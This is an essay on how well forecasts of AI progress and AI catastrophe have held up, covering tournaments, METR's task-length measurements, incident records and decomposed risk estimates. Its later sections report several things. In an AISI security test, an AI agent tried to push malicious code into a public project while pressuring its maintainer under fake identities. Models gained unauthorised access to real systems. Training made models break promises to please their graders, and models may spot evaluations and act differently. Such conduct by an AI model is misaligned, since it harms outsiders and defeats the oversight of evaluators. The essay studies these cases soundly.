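By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the XPT, the 2022 tournament, had answers. They concerned green energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons as well as AI. On four measures of AI, the results were much better than most participants had expected. Three are standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to the observed result:

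| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results was only two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which is weak evidence on its own. If the results were independent, the full set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But the same advances in language models probably led to all four, so the evidence is closer to one result than to four independent ones.

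Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

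In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The AI results give some reason to prefer the specialists' forecasts about AI, but the specialists may have done better there because people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to be the field that advanced quickly.

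### Simple rules were hard to beat

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules. One assumes a quantity will stay at its latest value, and the other assumes it will continue its recent trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule, though they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical member of that sample scored at about the third percentile of the tournament.

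Combining forecasts helped a great deal. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. This supports the practice of reporting a panel's median, and it suggests that anyone forecasting a quantity with a long record, such as cybercrime losses, should first draw the trend line and then have a good reason to depart from it. (AI forecasters are now competitive too: Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant margin.)

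Neither rule helps to forecast a disaster without precedent, because the no-change rule predicts that it will never happen and the trend rule has no trend to continue. Forecasters' short-term records don't help either, since accuracy on the settled questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks. Neither people who are alarmed about AI nor people who aren't can cite these results as proof of better judgement.

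### A trial with 153 beginners

Test scores are easy to measure, but governments care more about what people can do with AI. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed for the experiment. Each participant had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks.

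Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each group would succeed at all three:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 |
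| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who know this work best, were the furthest from the result. They mainly overestimated beginners, expecting 30% to succeed without any AI. Judging by the medians, they expected AI to add about ten percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters did. People who have done a task for years may forget how hard it was to learn. However, a group of 17 is small, and the institute warns against drawing firm conclusions from one rather noisy comparison.

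The trial had only 153 participants, and its two success rates correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. Chance could easily produce that difference. The result is also compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 13% for beginners with AI, so it rules out the large benefit that most forecasters expected but not a modest one. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or what effect newer models would have.

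Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own count, 26 of the 65 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute writes that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly.

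The forecasters reacted mildly to a large surprise, which makes sense if they thought the models of 2025 mattered little to the risk in 2028, or if they attributed most of the risk to causes other than beginners with chatbots. Their accuracy was also only weakly related to how worried they were. The 15 who predicted the trial best had started with a median risk estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. That gap is small given that the middle half of all answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

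The forecasters also said that if a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median forecast for the outbreak would be 0.7%. But after seeing the first result, they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They overestimated AI the first time, but they may now be underestimating it, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. A trial with current models would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

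The trial lowered the forecasts by about a third, whereas AI's unexpectedly early success on the virology test in the institute's earlier study of epidemic risk had been a reason to raise them. The trial was the more direct test of practical help.

### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

In 2025, LEAP's experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the forecast. Murphy and colleagues report a median probability of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

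A forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16 for this outcome, where 0 is perfect, while 30% gets 0.49 and 81% gets about 0.04. The median expert did reasonably well on that measure, but it ignores timing. The 60% covered about 15 years, and the proof arrived in the second. An expert who gave 60% overall and assumed the same chance each year would have put that chance at only about 6%. Anyone who expected most of the progress to come in the 2030s would have given 2026 less than that. The experts didn't state yearly probabilities, so their timing can't be scored, but few can have expected a proof this soon.

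LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, included a forecast with a much shorter deadline. It concerned AI models' "time horizon", which the evaluator METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for December.

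The experts had in effect predicted that the horizon would double about every seven months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models now reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. The 27-hour figure can't be compared directly with the forecasts, because it is for a 50% success rate, which always gives a longer horizon than a higher one would, and because METR had added longer and harder tasks.

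As a rough extrapolation, if the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from the Mythos result in May, it would have passed the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours within about two weeks and reached eight hours by early October 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while the corresponding dates were 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The 80% horizon may have grown more slowly than the 50% one, but its growth would have had to slow very sharply for the 3.4-hour forecast to be right.

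Some of this error was bad luck with timing. Progress on such measures jumps when a developer releases a new model, so a survey taken just before a jump will look worse than one taken just after. But earlier surveys missed in the same direction, which bad luck alone doesn't explain very well.

LEAP's panel has raised its estimates of AI's impact accordingly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the XPT, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but in the 2026 survey they expected both the eight-hour horizon and AGI somewhat earlier than the experts.

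A long time horizon also doesn't mean that AI is good at every kind of work. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. AI models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, and the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as code, which may be why progress on such work has surprised forecasters most.

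### A view of 2026 from 2021

Forecasters who took the trend lines more seriously have a better record on technology. The best-known example is "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, described each of the next five years. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed the post's main claims and found that the technical ones had mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't.

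More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text-prediction programs would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents that work in teams. In the same forecast, he closely estimated the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024 and said he expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant.

He accepts that he was wrong to expect a great surge of AI propaganda, and thinks it happened on a smaller scale than he feared. He also expected AI to shift people's political opinions, and says he was "probably just wrong about this". He predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological worlds with their own software, such as one for a coalition of Christians, but it didn't.

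Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track. It also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo argues that a forecaster can extend a trend line to predict a model's abilities, but has no such line for how voters will react to job losses or whether the US and China will negotiate. Political questions like these increasingly determine how AI turns out, so forecasters who did well in the early 2020s may not do well in the years ahead.

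Nardo's informal tally covers nine claims from the 2021 post, five right and four wrong, and a different selection might give a different balance. Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the story, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell which claims he was confident in and which were colourful detail. Many other people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember his post because so much of it came true. Even so, some of the technical claims were specific and unusual enough at the time that luck probably doesn't explain all of them.

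His group has since been surprised by the speed of progress. The November 2026 post *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the central estimate is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

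The group had not expected this. In August, Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, every member who took part thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. Their forecasts moved by at least a year in under three months, which shows how much these dates depend on the latest evidence, even among the people with perhaps the best record.

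### A million resolved forecasts

There is much more evidence on forecasts outside AI, and it is more favorable. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts covered 12 subject areas over a decade and came from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint of the study that later appeared in the journal *PNAS*, reports that events forecast at a given probability happened at close to that rate, even when the outcome was far off and information was scarce.

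The average hides some consistent errors. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, notes that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated that of events involving elections. Such errors can cancel out. Suppose a platform gives a 30% probability to equal numbers of conflicts and election results, and 25% of the conflicts and 35% of the election results happen. The platform will look perfectly calibrated at 30%, even though it overestimated the probability of the conflicts and underestimated that of the election results.

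The result for technology is fairly consistent with the XPT, although the two appear to conflict. The technology category includes every delayed product and missed launch date, and the XPT's participants were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. AI's performance on tests may be an exception to a general tendency to expect too much of technology too soon.

The biases found in the study don't show that forecasts of AI disasters are too high, even though such disasters involve technology and often conflict. A tendency to overestimate ordinary news events doesn't show whether a forecast of 0.3% should be 0.1% or 1%. The study's million forecasts also aren't a million independent trials, because one war or election can settle hundreds of related contracts. And none of them resolved on an AI catastrophe, since there hasn't been one.

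### Test scores, practical effects and harm

The record so far suggests that forecasting AI takes three separate skills. The first is forecasting how AI will perform on tests, where most groups have expected slower progress than occurred. The second is forecasting what happens when people use AI in practice. The evidence here is thinner, but the laboratory trial found a much smaller effect than forecasters expected. The third is forecasting harm, which also depends on who wants to cause damage, what protections are in place and how people respond.

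Because these skills are different, an error in one doesn't show which way a harm forecast is wrong. Take a forecaster who, with invented numbers, gives a 20% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability by 2028, a 50% chance that the ability would give real help to an attacker, and a 2% chance that such help would lead to a disaster that year. The forecast is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.2%

Suppose the ability then arrives early, but a trial suggests that the chance of real help is only 10%:

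1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%

The forecaster was badly wrong about both the ability and its usefulness, but the probability of a disaster hasn't changed. So the underestimates of test scores are not in themselves a reason to raise every forecast of catastrophe. They are a stronger reason to distrust the forecast dates, and for governments to introduce earlier any precautions they had planned for when AI reached a certain ability.

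Very few forecasts of AI harm have been tested against events. The XPT's 38 settled questions included measures of AI progress, but the institute mentions none about damage caused by AI in its account of them. The outbreak forecasts for 2028 can't be settled before the end of that year, and LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses are for 2031. The nearest thing to a settled record may be Kokotajlo's expectations about propaganda and persuasion, which were too pessimistic. But these were one person's views, stated without probabilities, about harms much milder than mass death.

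The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The 2030 results will be another good test of participants' views on AI's abilities, but a much weaker test of their views on catastrophe. Most participants thought an existential disaster by 2030 very unlikely, so a few years without one would be consistent with almost everyone's forecasts.

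## What evidence can test a disaster forecast before a disaster?

Most forecasts of AI disasters concern events decades away, but they usually imply something about the years before. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance by 2100 and someone who gives it 0.1% probably expect AI to behave differently in 2030. If the two can agree on an earlier event that should change their minds, they don't have to wait for the disaster to test their forecasts. But such events are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, a typical pair of opponents expected even the best question to narrow their disagreement by only about 5%.

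### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic search. They built a "conditional tree", a branching diagram that leads from nearer events to a distant outcome, which in their case study was AI reducing the human population below 5,000 before 2100. In structured interviews, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped produce 75 questions whose answers would change their views about AI risk. Each answer opens a new branch. For example, which event matters in 2050 may depend on whether AI revenue has soared or stalled by 2030.

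To measure how informative the questions were, the researchers asked eight superforecasters how likely extinction would be given different possible answers. A question has a high "value of information" if its answer is uncertain and different answers would lead to very different probabilities of extinction. Questions about alarming events with a one-in-a-million chance score low, and so do questions about near-certain events that everyone has already taken into account.

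The questions for 2030 from the trees were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. If the two sets were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. But people write platform questions for many purposes, and questions nine times as informative may still tell us little. The measure also reflects what eight superforecasters expected to learn, which only later events can check.

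Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction alongside the four questions that did best. Two will have answers by 2030: whether AI will cause an "administrative disempowerment" (broadly, the people in charge of some institution lose control of it), and whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, will double every two years from 2023. The other two run to 2050: whether someone will shut down an AI system because it seeks power, and whether an AI catastrophe will get an inadequate response.

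The revenue question is the easiest to settle but probably the least direct test, since revenue measures how fast AI spreads, not how well people control it. The shutdown question bears more directly on the danger but is harder to interpret, because a shutdown would be evidence both that an AI system had sought power and that people had noticed and could stop it.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance and a warning event a 20% chance, and thinks the disaster would have a 15% chance after the warning event. These numbers determine a fourth, the chance of disaster if the warning event doesn't occur:

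(0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15) ÷ 0.8 = 2.5%

The forecaster should therefore triple their 5% estimate to 15% if the warning event happens and halve it to 2.5% if it doesn't. But the warning has an 80% chance of not happening, so disasters without it account for 2 of the original 5 percentage points (0.8 × 2.5%), or 40% of the forecast risk.

The Brier score can measure how much it helps a forecaster to learn whether the warning event happened. Without that knowledge, the forecaster expects a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With it, they expect 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.045. Learning the answer would therefore remove only about 5% of the expected error, or about 10% by the logarithmic score, even though the warning event would raise the forecaster's probability of disaster from 5% to 15%.

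A second forecaster could disagree in several ways:

| Forecaster | Warning event | Disaster after it | Disaster without it | Disaster overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Thinks the warning event is likelier | 60% | 15% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Thinks the warning event means little | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Expects disasters to come without it | 20% | 15% | 10% | 11% |
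| Expects it to prompt strong precautions | 20% | 2% | 5.75% | 5% |

The forecaster in the bottom row agrees with the first about the overall risk but would revise it in the opposite direction after a warning. Some of LEAP's optimists reason this way. Forecasters also can't disagree about the overall risk alone. Someone who puts it at 1% must reject the 20% or the 15%, because together those figures give a 3% probability (20% × 15%) of a disaster preceded by the warning event.

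If the warning event happens, the forecaster who gave it a 60% chance gains a good deal of credibility over the one who gave it 20%. But the event can't show whether the chance that a disaster will follow is 15% or 5%. To learn about that chance without a disaster, researchers need evidence about the steps between the warning event and a disaster.

### What incident records count

Some evidence comes from records of smaller failures. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. People submit news reports, and editors group those about the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find such events in the news. The monitor separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI plausibly could have.

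The AI Incident Database probably held about 1,600 incidents by July 2026, since an entry from that month on its *Supply chains* page appears to be number 1633. The OECD's automated count is many thousands. The difference comes mostly from how the two collect and group reports, so neither total measures how often AI fails.

Even a single entry can be hard to count. Number 1633 covers 19 unsanctioned actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The actions took place in ten separate runs and involved models from two companies. A researcher could reasonably record them as one, ten or 19 incidents.

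Both records also depend on what journalists notice and what companies disclose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering files for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a chemical and biological safeguard that it had not noticed at the time. If a well-funded developer can overlook its own failures for months, a public database must miss many more.

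People also disagree about what a near miss means. In the four Anthropic cases, the models' instructions wrongly described their environment as a simulation with no internet access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in writing that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from this claim. The misconfiguration clearly mattered, but a careful model might have noticed that it had reached a real system, so the model's conduct could also be a cause.

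### Growing use, and the step from small to large

The number of AI incidents can rise because more people are using AI, even if AI isn't becoming less safe. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled, from about 100 million to about 300 million. If the total number of AI users also tripled, incidents per user fell by almost half.

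A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system needs the failure rate per use, but a forecaster of disasters needs the total number of failures, which can rise even as each use becomes safer. A failure rate should also count only the uses in which the failure was possible. The model probably had no way to reach the internet in most of the 481 million transcripts, so dividing the four cases by all of them would understate the rate.

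Counting small accidents is a poor way to estimate how often large ones will happen. Suppose ten AI accidents a year kill at least one person. If accidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one that kills at least 50 people should happen about every five years. If they become 100 times rarer, such an accident should happen about every 250 years. With hardly any large accidents on record, it is hard to tell which pattern holds. Some disasters may also have no smaller version to count. For example, a thousand faulty chatbot answers provide little evidence about whether an AI system would evade human control.

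### Has any event reached LEAP's threshold?

No event has clearly met LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but there are borderline cases, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They killed 189 people in 2018 and 157 in 2019, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the planes' noses down. The crashes are borderline because the software followed fixed rules, and most people would not call it AI.

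Military targeting is harder to classify. Journalists reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants as targets for bombing in Gaza. The army replied that its analysts had to verify targets independently. Whether a strike that killed 50 people would be "AI-driven" depends on how much of the decision the analysts made. The $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025 is below the financial threshold and combines many separate crimes.

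These rulings greatly change the base rate. Counting the two crashes gives two events in about ten years, and if that rate stayed constant, another by 2050 would be almost certain. Excluding them gives no events in that time, which is compatible with any annual risk from zero to about 26%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance, equivalent to about 4% a year, so both counts are compatible with their forecast but do little to confirm it.

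### A test that reached real people

In a controlled test, unlike in incident records, researchers know how many attempts were made and can repeat them with one thing changed. Sometimes a test also causes an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

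In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

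AISI accepts part of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. It also says it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. AISI could have applied more oversight, but nothing in its account suggests that it was trying to save time or money, so this is not a clear case of cutting corners.

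In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional. They returned models to the moment before the attack in a fully simulated environment and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

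Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments were always for continuing. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that human programmers commonly keep for their AI assistants. The researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused its behaviour, but the evidence that its actions differed from its answers doesn't depend on that reasoning.

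### Did newer models behave better?

The same team then built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether other models would attack outsiders. For each of eight models, they recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code and how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried.

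Anthropic's later models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at spotting tests. GPT-5.5's zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because when that model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. Suspecting a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might be more careful where it believed the targets were real.

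The incident and these experiments are most relevant to the prediction that an AI system could harm people as a side effect of pursuing a goal. Sceptics have complained that this prediction has little evidence, and it now has some. The agent deceived people because deception seemed useful for the task, although nobody had told it to. The evidence is much weaker for the prediction that AI will develop a drive for self-preservation or control. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its secure environment, and nothing it describes would meet the 2023 project's crux about models that copy themselves and evade shutdown.

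This case also gives optimists some support. A small failure came first, cautious people stopped it, and AISI responded with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. It is unclear whether governments and companies would respond as quickly to a warning that threatened a profitable product.

### Does training teach models to please their grader?

Another disputed step is whether training gives AI systems goals their developers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two are hard to tell apart because both earn high scores as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

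In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then took a test in which they could finish their task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

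| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version therefore followed its beliefs about the grader far more closely. The 87% was close to its rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so the belief that graders reward completion did little to reduce its honesty, while the belief that they reward honesty made it much more honest. But honesty that depends on a grader's approval might disappear when the model thinks no grader is present, or that the grader is easy to fool.

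On 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over the training run, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to a version of an openly available model that others had trained to cheat on its tests. The modified model shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

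These results support the prediction that more reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' wishes. They don't show that such models have long-term plans or would seek power. The o3 versions also had none of the safety training that a released model receives. The study gives a reason to treat good results on other tests as weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model that acts to get a good grade may behave better when it detects signs of an evaluation.

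### METR's review of a "low" risk

Developers have to combine such evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Its argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

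Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment, dated 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July, but their reasoning differed, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

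Whether a low risk rating will hold for later models depends on why the risk is low. If the models are well aligned, the risk may stay low as they improve. But if they just aren't capable enough yet to cause a catastrophe, the rating becomes less reassuring as their capabilities grow, and METR's measurements suggest that this is happening fast. A forecaster could therefore accept METR's conclusion about July 2026 and still raise their estimate for 2030.

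METR could not check much of the evidence itself. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change while Anthropic checked the review.

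Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. METR received extensive private data for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's findings on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

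In the October review, METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which limits how much a "low" rating should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also report "low" 10% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" rating should reduce the forecaster's estimate from 20% to about 3%. If they would report "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, the rating should reduce the estimate only to about 14%.

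## Can the probability of a disaster be calculated, and is it firm enough to act on?

A government can't work out how much a precaution is worth from a risk rating of "low", even if evaluators agree on the rating. When there are no past disasters to count, analysts can calculate a probability by dividing a disaster into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the estimates.

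### Six steps to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calculated the probability of one kind of disaster, in which AI systems take power from people while pursuing goals that nobody meant them to have. The systems would have to outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science or hacking, and make plans based on a good understanding of how power works. The calculation divides the path to disaster into steps, and the probability of each step assumes that all the earlier ones have happened.

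Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters review the argument, with funding from Carlsmith's employer. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median forecasts as of May 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
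|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
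| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically worsens humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| All six (product) | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They gave the last three 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether unsafe systems would do enormous damage and whether people could still stop them afterwards. The last step is partly an ethical question, since someone might think that a future run by AI could be good. Without that step, Carlsmith's total is 5.4% and the superforecasters' is 0.5%.

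Splitting a forecast into steps also makes it easier to update. AI agents now carry out long software tasks, and companies compete to sell them, so some readers may consider the first two steps almost certain. If both are set to 100%, the overall probability is 9.9% using Carlsmith's other figures and 0.3% using the superforecasters'. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had never considered his earlier estimate of 5% firm. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

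### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole chain directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. This gap could arise even if each forecaster's estimates were consistent. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 20% and 100%, a second gives 100% and 20%, and a third gives 20% to both. The median for each step is 20%, which implies 4% overall, but two of the three people put the overall probability at 20%, so that is the median of their overall estimates.

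It could also be a sign of bias. People rarely like to say 99%. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single step can't get above 53% for a chain of six steps, or 35% for a chain of ten, even if the outcome is almost inevitable. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may estimate each step as if today's world still existed. But if AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, governments would probably have ignored several warnings, which would be a reason to expect them to handle the next stage badly too.

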